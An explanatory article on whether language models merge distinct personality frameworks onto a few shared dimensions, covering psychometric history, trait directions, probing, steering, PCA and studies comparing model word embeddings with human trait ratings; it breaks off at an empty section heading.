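# Do language models collapse distinct personality frameworks onto a few shared latent dimensions?

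## What would it mean for a language model to collapse personality frameworks?

A personality framework is a fixed set of traits or types for describing people, usually with a questionnaire that places a person within it. Psychologists use many competing frameworks. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes all the popular ones, so a user can describe someone to a model in the terms of any of them.

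Ruth is a fictional land surveyor. On the Big Five, the framework researchers use most, she scores at the 20th percentile for extraversion, the 35th for agreeableness, the 90th for conscientiousness, the 40th for neuroticism and the 80th for openness. On the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which grew out of Carl Jung's theory of types, her type is INTJ. A colleague describes her in plain words as someone who plans her week on Sunday evening, turns down most invitations, reads about old bridges for pleasure, and last year returned a fee because she found a mistake in her own survey.

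Suppose a model reads all three. Its internal state might then contain three different descriptions of Ruth, each with details that the others lack. Or the model might represent the scores, the type and the sentences as one position on a few common axes, something like kind to cruel and bold to timid. People usually mean the second outcome when they say that a model "collapses" personality frameworks. But the word covers several different claims, and a result that supports one can have no bearing on another.

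### The frameworks

The Big Five came out of half a century of statistical work on the words people use to describe one another. That work started from an inventory of 18,000 terms, according to *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026). The five traits are extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation), conscientiousness (order and self-control), neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and irritation, which many researchers reverse and call emotional stability) and openness (curiosity and imagination). Everyone gets a score on every trait rather than being assigned a type. The evidence for the Big Five is good by the standards of psychology. *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* tried to replicate 78 published links between Big Five traits and life outcomes, with a median sample of 1,504 people.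 In 87% of the attempts, the result was significant and in the expected direction, though the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. The evidence is weaker across cultures. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 233 publications and found the strongest support for two long Big Five inventories, but no instrument fully met the standard that would justify comparing average scores between cultures. Openness holds up least well outside Western samples.

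HEXACO has six traits. It adds honesty-humility, which runs from sincere and modest to sly and greedy, and it changes what two other traits cover: a quick temper counts towards neuroticism in the Big Five but towards low agreeableness in HEXACO. *Meta-Analytic Investigations of the HEXACO Personality Inventory(-Revised)* (Moshagen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2019) pooled 549 samples with 316,133 people and found fairly high reliability, and good agreement between people's ratings of themselves and others' ratings of them. The six traits correlate only weakly with one another, apart from a moderate link between honesty-humility and agreeableness. *The Nomological Net of the HEXACO Model of Personality*, a synthesis of 426 meta-analyses, suggests that each trait has its own domain of outcomes. Honesty-humility was associated with exploitation of others, for instance, and conscientiousness with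 duty. Ruth's returned fee falls under honesty-humility, and her Big Five scores and type give little information about it.

Jung's scheme starts from four mental functions (thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition), each of which can point outward or inward, making eight in all. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people by four either-or preferences (extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving), which yields sixteen four-letter types. A theory called type dynamics translates those letters back into a ranking of Jung's functions. *The Case Against Type Dynamics* (Reynierse, 2009) includes a table in which an INTJ leads with introverted intuition, backed by extraverted thinking, while an INTP leads with introverted thinking, backed by extraverted intuition. The two types differ by only one letter, yet they share neither of their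 top two functions. So two schemes built from the same questionnaire can give different answers about which people are alike.

Reynierse argues that type dynamics has little empirical support and should be abandoned. The evidence for the types themselves is also weak. *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989) compared the MBTI with a Big Five inventory in 468 adults and found no support for truly distinct types. The MBTI instead measured four fairly independent dimensions, which matched aspects of four of the Big Five. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 193 studies and reported high internal consistency, from 0.845 to 0.921, meaning that questions on the same scale agree with one another. Its sample included no studies of the test's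 structure or of whether people get the same result twice. Internal consistency is a minimal requirement for a test, and it doesn't show whether people fall into sixteen types.

The Enneagram is a typology of nine strategies for dealing with oneself and others. According to a primer for psychiatry residents, *The Enneagram*, each type has its own basic fear and basic desire, so the scheme describes motives more than behaviour. A 2021 systematic review with the same main title covered 104 samples and found mixed evidence. Statistical analyses of the questionnaires usually found fewer than nine dimensions.

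The dark triad covers less of personality than the other frameworks. It consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and psychopathy, which may not be three distinct traits. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis, found them substantially correlated with one another and tied mainly to agreeableness in the Big Five and honesty-humility in HEXACO. *A Critical Appraisal of the Dark-Triad Literature and Suggestions for Moving Forward* adds that current measures of Machiavellianism and psychopathy are hard to tell apart.

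A language model can still learn a badly validated framework. Plenty of people write about their Enneagram type, and a model that predicts text well has to pick up how they write about it. Validation matters because, if two human traits are nearly the same, a model that treats them that way has made no mistake.

### Embeddings, activations and trait directions

A language model first converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding is a vector that represents a word or a text, and training arranges embeddings so that related meanings tend to lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

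A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a new vector, called an activation, for each token. In a large model, this vector contains several thousand numbers. It reflects the token and the text before it, so the activation at the end of a paragraph about Ruth can carry information about Ruth.

Many researchers suspect that models encode a trait roughly as a direction in this space, along which activations shift as the trait gets stronger. The simplest way to look for such a trait direction is to subtract one average from another:

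v = (mean activation when the trait is high) − (mean activation when the trait is low)

In a tiny model whose activations have three numbers, extraverted characters might average (4, 1, 2) and introverted ones (1, 1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (3, 0, −1), where the middle number is zero because it is the same in both groups. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on full-size models in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. They had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire on the eight Jungian functions. For each function, they took the ten highest and ten lowest scorers, asked the model five open-ended questions in each character's role, and averaged the activations over its answers.

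The subtraction picks up every difference between the groups. If the ten most extraverted characters also happen to be kinder, v contains some kindness. This matters for collapse, since the choice of characters can make two trait directions look alike even if the model represents the traits separately.

Regression is the main alternative. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They fitted the equation s = w·a + b, where s is the trait score, a is the average activation of the characters with that score, and the weights w are the trait direction. This uses the whole range of scores, not only the extremes. In both studies, however, the scores come from a model playing a role, so the directions show what the model treats as extraversion or introverted intuition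 in a character, which may not match how those traits work in people.

A trait direction has two uses. A researcher can read from it, by projecting a new activation onto the direction and treating the result as an estimate of the trait; a tool that does this is a linear probe. Or the researcher can write to it, which is steering:

new activation = old activation + α·v

In the tiny model, steering the activation (2, 5, 2) with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 5, 1.5), and the model continues computing from the new activation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way and suppresses the trait. Papers scale the push differently. Zai and colleagues set its size relative to the activation's length, so a strength of 0.1 moves the activation by a tenth of that length. When Frising and Balcells went beyond 0.4 in either direction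 on their own scale, the output became gibberish.

A successful probe proves that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it. Steering is a way to check, since a push along a direction the model doesn't use should change nothing.

### Counting dimensions

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers both usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to work out how many dimensions underlie a set of descriptions. PCA treats each person as a point, with one coordinate for each thing measured, such as a questionnaire answer or a number in an activation. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue.

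Suppose there are four components with eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1. The total is 10, so the top two explain 80% of the variance. Where to stop counting is a judgement call, and the participation ratio avoids it by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares:

(6 + 2 + 1 + 1)² / (6² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 100/42 ≈ 2.4

The participation ratio would be 4 if all four eigenvalues were equal and 1 if only one were non-zero. Here it is 2.4, so the points are spread as if they had about two and a half dimensions. They still have four, and the last two components together hold a fifth of the variance.

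Factor analysis is often confused with PCA, but it assumes that each answer is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus a remainder specific to that question. PCA doesn't separate out these remainders, so its components summarize all the variance. If the answers to two questions about sociability correlate at 0.6, the first principal component explains 80% of their total variance. A single factor with equal weight on both questions explains 60%, because it accounts only for the variance they share. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable, which matters when comparing a study of activations (mostly PCA) with a study of questionnaires (often factor analysis).

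Factors may also correlate with one another if the analyst allows it, whereas principal components are always uncorrelated. Perpendicular axes in a PCA, of people or of a model, are therefore not evidence that the underlying traits are independent. *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, points out that the Big Five are conceptually independent because researchers found them "with a method that enforced independence".

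The results also depend on the sample. If PCA is run on a cast of heroes and villains, the first component will probably separate the two groups, but it will reflect some other difference if the sample is forty surveyors.

### Overlap, concentration and loss

"Collapse" can now mean three things.

*Overlap* is the claim that different frameworks describe partly the same traits, or that a model uses the same directions for them. Some overlap is correct, so it counts against a model only where it exceeds the overlap in humans. Ludeke and colleagues pooled human studies that correlated HEXACO scales with their Big Five counterparts. *The effects of autonomous sensory meridian response (ASMR) on mood*, which used a HEXACO questionnaire, lists their correlations as 0.81 for extraversion, 0.76 for conscientiousness, 0.74 for openness, 0.52 for emotionality and neuroticism, and only 0.37 for agreeableness.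 A model would therefore be wrong about people if it had unrelated directions for the two extraversion scales, or a single direction for the two agreeableness scales, which share a name but differ in content.

*Concentration* is the claim that most of the variance among persona descriptions lies along a few axes. PCA and the participation ratio measure how concentrated the variance is. The claim can be tested on descriptions drawn from a single framework, or from no framework at all.

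*Loss* is the claim that distinctions between people can no longer be recovered from the model's representation. Ruth and a second surveyor might have the same scores and type, but the second kept the fee. Loss would mean that nothing in the activations separates them, even after the model has read about the fee. This is the claim that matters most for anyone who wants a model to represent an individual, and it is the hardest to establish.

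A model can concentrate nearly all its variance on a few axes and still preserve information on the others. For example, a model might encode two unrelated traits, warmth and punctuality, each of which is either high or low. Warm people sit at +3 on one axis and cold people at −3. On a perpendicular axis, punctual people sit at +0.3 and unpunctual people at −0.3. Wording, topic and everything else about the text scatter the points with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each axis. The warmth axis then explains about 99% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.02, so by either measure this is a one-dimensional model of people. Yet a probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate gets punctuality wrong only about once in 700 tries, because 0.3 is three times the standard deviation.

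If the scatter rises to 3 on both axes, the same probe is wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. But the share of variance on the warmth axis falls to 66%, and the participation ratio rises to 1.8. The representation therefore looks richer even though it has become practically useless for telling punctual people from unpunctual ones. How well a trait can be read depends on its signal relative to the scatter along its own direction, which ranking components by size doesn't measure.

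Real networks at least sometimes behave like the first case. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that has to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the top principal components shows clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one, even though the network's final step uses both in the same way, to make a yes-or-no decision.

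*Personality Latents* (2026) found something similar with personality. It derived a vector for each person from their writing, without personality labels, then trained probes to predict the four MBTI preferences of people the probes had not seen. All four probes did better than chance. The best, thinking versus feeling, reached an AUC of 0.741, which means it correctly ranks a random thinking type and a random feeling type about 74% of the time. The worst, sensing versus intuition, reached 0.644. The directions for the four preferences were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.105. None of the ten largest principal components correlated significantly with any of the preferences, so looking only at those components would have suggested that the vectors held no information about MBTI type.

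Frising and Balcells found the same gap in Llama. At the last token of the prompt, the directions of greatest variance were almost perpendicular to the trait directions found by regression. This led them to ask whether a model encodes personality as several independent factors or as one shared low-dimensional structure "with small deviations". If the toy example is any guide, those small deviations could account for much of what distinguishes one person from another.

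The probes in *Personality Latents* are far from perfect, but an AUC of 0.644 doesn't show whether information was lost. The vectors may have dropped information that the writing contained, or people's writing may not reveal much about whether they prefer sensing or intuition. To tell these apart, we need to know how well anybody could do from the same text. The surveyors are a cleaner test because the text states that one returned the fee and the other kept it. If a probe with plenty of examples still can't separate such pairs, the model has lost something. If it can, a probe alone still can't show whether the model's answers about the two women differ as they should.

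## How many dimensions do human descriptions of personality have?

A language model that places everyone on three or four axes may be discarding information, or it may have learned how people talk about one another. To judge which, we need to know how many dimensions human descriptions of personality have. Psychologists have been trying to count them since the 1930s, and their answers range from one to hundreds.

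### From the dictionary to five factors

Most of the evidence comes from research on trait words. This research rests on the lexical hypothesis, the claim that the personality differences that matter to people become words in their language. *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (Saucier and Goldberg, 2001) explains that using words also helps with a sampling problem. It's hard to show that a set of questionnaire items covers personality fairly, because there is no limit to the items people can write, whereas a dictionary holds a limited number of trait words.

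In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched a dictionary of about 400,000 words and collected 17,953 that describe people. They classified only 4,504 as traits. The rest were temporary states ("frantic"), judgments of a person's worth ("insignificant") and a large miscellaneous group. Independent judges agreed on the sorting only about 47% of the time.

Later researchers continued to shorten the lists of personality terms, and at each step they had to decide what counts as personality. Warren Norman's team started from an updated list of 18,125 terms and kept roughly 2,800 that named stable traits. Lewis Goldberg removed rare words and those that seemed least like lasting dispositions, which left 1,710, and later cut the list to 540. Saucier and Goldberg used the 435 most familiar adjectives.

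Participants then rate how well each word describes them, or someone they know. Goldberg's later list of 100 adjectives uses a scale from 1 (extremely inaccurate) to 9 (extremely accurate), according to UBC Sauder's *Trait Descriptive Adjectives (TDA)*. The researchers correlate every word with every other word across everyone rated. If people who get high ratings for "organized" also tend to get them for "thorough", factor analysis places the two words on the same factor. Saucier and Goldberg had over 500 self-descriptions and nearly 400 descriptions of other people for the 435 adjectives, and they found five factors much like those in earlier studies.

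Goldberg (1993), in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, recounts that Louis Thurstone found five factors as early as 1934, using 60 adjectives that 1,300 raters applied to someone they knew well. Raymond Cattell later claimed at least a dozen, but other researchers who reanalysed his variables could replicate only five. John Digman believed there were ten until 1978, when he was preparing some classic correlation tables for his students. He found clerical errors in two of Cattell's tables, and noticed that the factors from different studies matched closely when he extracted five but no longer matched when he extracted six or more.

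Digman's observation is a better argument for five factors than any amount of explained variance, because it concerns whether separate groups of people and researchers arrive at the same factors. But the same test can also support other numbers of factors.

### Why the number is partly a choice

Eigenvalues rarely settle how many factors there are. *Big Two Supplemental Tables*, which accompanies a set of lexical studies, lists the first nine for 502 Filipino trait terms: 37.6, 19.6, 12.1, 8.3, 6.8, 6.7, 6.3, 5.5 and 5.3. The values drop steeply at first and then decline gradually, and the fifth and sixth differ by only 0.1. If the ratings are standardized, their total variance is 502, so the first five factors, which summarize what the words share, cover only about 17% of it. Some of the rest is noise, such as careless answers, and some is specific to single words.

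Saucier and Goldberg compared studies in 13 languages and found some regularity in what appears as researchers extract more factors:

| Factors extracted | What usually appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | Good qualities versus bad ones |
| 2 | Dynamism (energy and self-assertion) and social propriety |
| 3 | Broad versions of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness |
| 4 or more | Sociability, warmth, orderliness and anxiety, each on a different factor |
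| 5 | The Big Five in English and German; in Italian and Hungarian, two agreeableness factors and no factor for intellect |
| 7 | If the list includes purely evaluative words, a factor for terms such as "evil" and "vicious" |

The row for one factor has less support than it appears to, because few of the studies reported a one-factor solution. Still, structures with few factors tend to replicate best. When Saucier combined eight American samples, totalling 3,062 people, structures of one, two and three factors all replicated better than five. In *The Factor Structure of Greek Personality Adjectives*, Saucier, Georgiades and colleagues started from 3,302 Greek adjectives and found that the one- and two-factor structures were the most stable. *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014) analysed 11 lexical studies jointly and found three core factors: dynamism, affiliation and order.

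This is roughly as expected, since a factor that draws on more words is more stable. But that doesn't make three the right number, because a three-factor scheme leaves out most of what is distinctive about anxiety and curiosity. Both matter when describing a person, even if their exact boundaries vary between languages.

The number of factors also depends on which words are included. Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, had 15 judges sort 500 familiar English descriptors into dispositions, states, social evaluations and physical appearance. The dispositions gave the Big Five. Adding the evaluations and the words about appearance produced two more factors, one for attractiveness and one for extreme negative terms, while the three-factor solution hardly changed.

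Routine data processing can change how many dimensions researchers find. Lexical researchers usually rescale each participant's ratings to the same average and spread, which removes the effect of habits such as agreeing with everything. In a Turkish study that Saucier and Goldberg describe, the Big Five appeared only after this step. Without it, parts of extraversion and intellect fused into one factor.

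After choosing the number of dimensions, a researcher still has to choose where to put the axes. Suppose the word "warm" has a loading (its correlation with a factor, when the factors are uncorrelated) of 0.6 on sociability and 0.6 on kindness. If we turn both axes by 45 degrees, "warm" loads 0.85 on one of them and 0 on the other. The ratings are the same, but "warm" now describes a nearly pure trait instead of a blend. Two models of personality can therefore span the same space even if all their axes differ. Goldberg compares this to mapmaking, where many sets of perpendicular coordinates could describe the globe equally well and mapmakers had to agree on one. In practice, warmth belongs to extraversion in Paul Costa and Robert McCrae's questionnaire but to agreeableness in the lexical Big Five.

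### Six factors, two, or one

The best-supported rival to the Big Five is HEXACO, which has six factors, including a separate one for honesty-humility. Its lexical basis is a finding by Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), who reported in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* that Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish yield a similar six-factor solution. Earlier work had found hints of the sixth factor, with one for integrity in Hungarian data and one for truthfulness in Korean data. Saucier's *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* also concluded that the case for an alternative to the Big Five is strong.

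The six-factor results are harder to dismiss than most cross-cultural evidence because the researchers began with each language's own words. A translated questionnaire is an easier test because, as Saucier (2005) points out, many different structures might replicate if researchers translate a fixed set of items and rotate the results towards the structure they expect.

Other psychologists looked for fewer dimensions. In 1997, Digman analysed the correlations among Big Five scores in 14 datasets and proposed two higher-order factors. Alpha combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and beta combines extraversion and openness. Colin DeYoung renamed them stability and plasticity and tentatively linked them to the brain's serotonin and dopamine systems.

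Big Five scores can correlate even though the usual method makes the factors independent, because the scores are sums of questionnaire answers and most answers reflect more than one factor. "Adventurous" might reflect both extraversion and openness. If it counts towards the extraversion score, people high in openness will get slightly higher extraversion scores, even if the two underlying factors are unrelated. Michael Ashton and colleagues argued in 2009 that such blends could explain the correlations without any higher-order factors. The statistical case for Digman's model is also weak. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed his 14 datasets with more appropriate methods, and in almost all of them the model fitted poorly, gave improper solutions (impossible values, such as a negative variance), or both.

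The most extreme proposal is a general factor of personality, a single factor on which most desirable traits load together. *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* shows how the same data can seem to support both this and the two-factor model. Two principal components explained 60% of the variance in Big Five scores, and the first alone explained 38%. If the five scores were unrelated, each component would explain 20%, so the scores do share some variance. But the first component leaves 62% of the variance unexplained, and openness loads only weakly on it (0.26, against roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the other four traits).

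Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017), in *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP*, argue that the general factor of personality (GFP) reflects a real characteristic of people, drawing on research on personality disorders and on animals. A common reading is that the factor reflects social effectiveness. In support of this reading, a meta-analysis with 144,117 participants linked the general factor to supervisors' ratings of job performance, so it doesn't only reflect how people like to see themselves.

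The main alternative is that some people describe themselves more favourably than others, which raises their scores on every desirable trait at once and makes the scores correlate. According to the blog Replication Index, DeYoung's own 2006 study, which combined self-reports with ratings by others, found strong evidence for such a bias. The blog also reports that agreeableness and conscientiousness scores on a 100-item questionnaire correlate at 0.20, and that their loadings on a factor for evaluative bias are 0.41 and 0.36. Multiplying the loadings gives 0.15, so that factor alone would produce about three-quarters of the correlation.

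The wording of questions seems to be part of the problem. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020) found that many items ask how competently someone does a thing, and that answers to those items create a higher-order factor. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* describes a 120-item inventory with more neutral wording, which kept a clear five-factor structure with reliabilities close to 0.90. So the five traits don't depend on flattering wording, but the general factor seems to depend on it quite a lot. The job-performance result suggests that part of the general factor may remain after the bias is removed, but it doesn't justify describing a person's character with one number.

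### Traits below the five

Goldberg describes a hierarchy of personality traits in which the Big Five are at the highest level that still describes behaviour, with only general evaluation above them. He writes that supporters of the Big Five never meant to reduce personality to "a mere five traits".

One questionnaire splits each of the five traits into two aspects. Conscientiousness becomes industriousness and orderliness, and agreeableness becomes compassion and politeness. Costa and McCrae's 240-item questionnaire splits each trait into six narrower facets. Facets divide further into nuances, which can be as narrow as a single question. Ruth, the land surveyor, is at the 90th percentile for conscientiousness. A colleague who works just as hard but never plans anything could have the same score. Their aspect scores would differ, though, and so would their answers to a single question about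 planning the week.

The extra detail has practical value. René Mõttus and colleagues have found that individual questionnaire items generally predict life outcomes better than the five broad scores do, even for people whose data weren't used to fit the prediction. Structures with more factors also tend to predict more, but they replicate less consistently across samples and languages. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, complains that psychologists treat hierarchies of factors as real things without examining how useful they are. If usefulness is the standard, no single level of the hierarchy is correct. Five scores may be enough to compare the average personalities of two professions, but far too few to predict what Ruth will do with an overpayment.

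### Impressions of other people

Social psychologists also found a small number of axes, using a different method. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg, Carnot Nelson and P. S. Vivekananthan asked students to sort about sixty trait words into groups that would go together in the same person. They treated two traits as close if many students put them in the same group. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a map so that the distances match the judgements as well as possible. They could interpret the map using two directions. One ran from socially good to socially bad, roughly from sociable and warm to cold and unpopular. The other ran from intellectually good to intellectually bad, roughly from intelligent and skilful to foolish and clumsy.

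Susan Fiske and colleagues later based an influential theory of how people judge individuals and groups on two similar axes, warmth and competence. Warmth is about whether someone means well, and competence is about whether they can act on their intentions. Both have a good end and a bad end, which makes it hard to separate what a trait describes from whether people approve of it.

Dean Peabody separated evaluation from description using sets of four words, such as "generous", "thrifty", "extravagant" and "stingy". Generous and extravagant people both spend freely, but only "generous" is a compliment; "thrifty" and "stingy" differ in the same way. Peabody asked how likely a generous person is to be thrifty, which is also a compliment but describes the opposite behaviour, and how likely to be extravagant, which describes similar behaviour but is a criticism. Across many such sets, Goldberg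 reports, Peabody found one large dimension of general evaluation and two descriptive ones: assertiveness, and tight versus loose control of impulses. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody, in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, found two similar descriptive factors in English and in German after controlling for evaluation by different methods. So a dominant good-to-bad axis can coexist with real descriptive distinctions.

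Another well-known scheme, Jerry Wiggins's interpersonal circle, has two axes, warmth and dominance. A dominant person may be incompetent, so the circle isn't equivalent to the warmth and competence model, even though both have an axis called warmth.

### Do the dimensions belong to people or to words?

All of this evidence relies on language, so the structure could come from the words themselves. Peabody had four students judge how similar trait words are in meaning, rather than rate people, and their judgements gave the Big Five plus a small sixth factor for values. Goldberg and Peabody found that the structure of such judgements was very similar, though not identical, to that of ratings of actual people.

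In the 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade took this point much further with their systematic distortion hypothesis, which holds that people who rate someone from memory fill in the links between behaviours from the meanings of the words. For example, in a study of 30 boys at a summer camp in 1931, boasting about past exploits and talking a lot at the table correlated at only 0.20 in the records observers made at the time. In the ratings made afterwards, they correlated at 0.66.

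Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies that allowed them to compare how behaviours were related in observers' original records, how the same behaviours were related in observers' later ratings, and how similar the words for them were in meaning. The pattern in the later ratings closely matched the pattern of meanings, with an average correlation of 0.75, but its correlation with the pattern in the original records was only about 0.25. They didn't deny that people differ in stable ways, but they argued that observers had largely invented the organization of those differences into broad traits.

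Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, blamed the way observers kept the original records. An observer who must choose one label for each act will write down either "boasts" or "talks a lot", so the two can hardly correlate, even in boys who do both. Later ratings don't have this limit, because a boy can score high on every scale.

To show this, Romer and Revelle gave eight graduate students 32 short descriptions of fictional men, such as one of Rick being self-confident at a meeting. Four students picked the single best trait for each description from a list of eight, and the other four rated each description on all eight traits. Everyone later rated the men from memory. The students who picked one trait showed the familiar pattern, in which word meanings matched the memory ratings (0.67) better than the immediate records (0.40). For those who rated all eight traits, word meanings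 matched the immediate ratings slightly better than the memory ratings (0.71 against 0.63), and the two sets of ratings agreed closely (0.91).

The experiment shows that the recording method can produce the effect. It doesn't show that real behaviour is organized into traits, because the descriptions already contained trait words and there was no behaviour to observe. Another experiment found a bias that doesn't depend on memory. *Correlational bias in observer ratings* (Berman and Kenny, 1976) varied how strongly traits were correlated in the people being rated. Participants' assumptions about which traits belong together affected both immediate and delayed ratings, by about the same amount whatever the true correlation was. *Observations versus assessments of personality* also found substantial biases in 49 people's ratings of capuchin monkeys, which it compared with 146 measurements of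 the monkeys' behaviour.

McCrae and Costa regard the appearance of the five factors in both self-reports and ratings by others as one of the strongest arguments for them, but it answers only part of the objection. If two acquaintances agree that Ruth is more orderly than her neighbour, their shared vocabulary can't explain it, because the words mean the same whichever woman they describe. Agreement between raters, and the links between trait scores and later life outcomes, are therefore good evidence that people really differ on these traits. But raters who share a language may also share its assumptions about which traits go together, and could reproduce the same factors partly for that reason. The exact correlations between traits reflect both human behaviour and the meanings of words.

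A language model could acquire much of the human structure from word meanings, so a close match to that structure doesn't by itself show that the model has learned how traits go together in actual people.

### How far the frameworks overlap in people

John (2008) presents the Big Five as a common framework that can represent other personality systems, and McCrae and Costa spent much of the 1980s testing that idea on one questionnaire after another. In 1989 they compared the Big Five with the Myers-Briggs questionnaire and found correlations of about 0.7 between introversion–extraversion and the Big Five's extraversion, and between intuition and openness. The correlations between feeling and agreeableness, and between judging and conscientiousness, were weaker, at a little under 0.5. No Myers-Briggs scale corresponds to neuroticism.

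Squaring the correlation between two scales gives the share of variance they have in common. Intuition and openness share about half their variance, but feeling and agreeableness share only about a fifth, even though their descriptions sound much alike. A model that treats "feeling type" as a synonym for "agreeable" would merge two traits that are largely separate in people. Treating intuition as openness would be a smaller mistake, and inferring how anxious someone is from their four Myers-Briggs letters would be a different kind of mistake.

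Traits in different frameworks don't always correspond one to one, either. Hans Eysenck's three-factor model includes psychoticism, which he considered more basic than agreeableness or conscientiousness. Goldberg and a colleague found that Eysenck's psychoticism scale measures a blend of the two, with its items spread fairly evenly between them. In an accurate language model, no single Big Five direction would match psychoticism, but a combination of low agreeableness and low conscientiousness could represent it.

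## What dimensions appear when models compare trait words?

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so researchers can correlate trait words and extract factors from the correlations, as psychologists do with people's ratings. The similarities between words come from how people use them in text rather than from participants' ratings.

Different studies of how models compare trait words have found five, three, two or one dimension. In another study, the groups of words didn't form a usable model of personality. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers extracted their data from the models in different ways.

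### Filling in a blank

In *Language modeling for personality prediction*, Cutler (2021) tried three ways of getting a vector for a trait word from RoBERTa, a model Facebook trained to fill in missing words in text. The obvious way was to write "I am a tactful person" and take the model's vector for "tactful". With the adjectives Louis Thurstone used in 1934, this gave factors with no visible connection to personality. The most extreme words included "peevish", "haughty" and "impetuous", which were most popular in books over a century ago. Using a vector for the whole sentence was no better, because it mainly separated compound words from the rest.

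Cutler then had the model fill in the blank in "My personality can be described as ___ and tactful", and used the vector for the blank. To predict the missing word, the model has to represent which words people put next to "tactful" when they describe someone. Two clear factors appeared. One ran from courteous, tolerant and patient to spiteful, domineering and haughty, and the other from impetuous, frivolous and unconventional to solemn, tidy and systematic. They resembled John Digman's two higher-order factors, alpha and beta, more than the Big Five.

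The two factors explained 29.4% of the variance, as much as the next eight combined. Two lists with no words in common, one of 143 basic adjectives and one of 881 less common ones, produced almost the same two factors (correlations of 0.96 and 0.93). A list of 1,005 words added a third factor for strength of will. These results came from the same model that had seemed to contain no personality structure, so failing to find structure in one kind of vector is weak evidence that the whole model lacks it.

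Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, extended the method to make a direct comparison with human ratings. They used DeBERTa, a newer model from Microsoft, and the 435 adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg had asked people to rate. They put each adjective into the sentence "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and [adjective] personality", which has two blanks because one blank favours short, common words. DeBERTa computed a vector of 1,024 numbers at each blank, and Cutler and Condon averaged the two vectors.

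This gave them a table with 435 columns, one per adjective, and 1,024 rows. The human table had the same columns and 899 rows, one for each description of oneself or someone else. They correlated all 94,395 pairs of columns in each table. The correlation had the same sign in both tables for 75.1% of pairs, and only 4.5% of pairs correlated significantly in the human ratings but had the opposite sign in the model. The model's correlations were nearly three times as large on average (0.248 against 0.086, ignoring sign), a difference Cutler and Condon attribute to noise in the human ratings.

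They then ran PCA on both tables and compared the components using the congruence coefficient, which is the cosine similarity between two lists of loadings:

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the loading of word i on a human component and yᵢ is its loading on the model's component. The coefficients for the first three unrotated components were 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Cutler and Condon adopt a standard that treats 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity, which only the first component meets. When they combined eight differently worded sentences, the coefficients rose to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81.

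"Amiable", "sincere" and "generous" had the highest loadings on the first component. The second ran from "impetuous" and "excitable" to "sedate" and "restrained", and the third from "exacting" and "decisive" to "lax" and "gullible". These three are close to affiliation, dynamism and order, the three factors that recur across human languages. The match with the Big Five did not extend beyond them. The fourth component mixed neuroticism with openness ("melancholic", "emotional", "philosophical", "complex"), and only seven of the 435 words loaded mainly on the fifth.

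Cutler and Condon checked these results with word lists ranging from 83 to 17,913 terms and with 18 models. The first three components recurred with every list, with seven of the eight sentences, and with the larger general-purpose models. But none of the 18 models produced a separate component for neuroticism or openness. One model, trained to detect toxic comments, produced only one clear component.

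DeBERTa had fairly accurate information about words for anxiety, even though they formed no large component of their own. Its nearest neighbours for "fearful" were "insecure", "cowardly" and "fretful", which is about what a person would choose. Cutler and Condon also took each word's correlations with all the others and checked how well they matched between the model and the ratings. For the ten words that best mark neuroticism, the average match was 0.69, compared with 0.82 for agreeableness. The model therefore concentrated trait information in a few large components, but there is much less evidence that it lost the information about neuroticism.

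### Describing the author of a story

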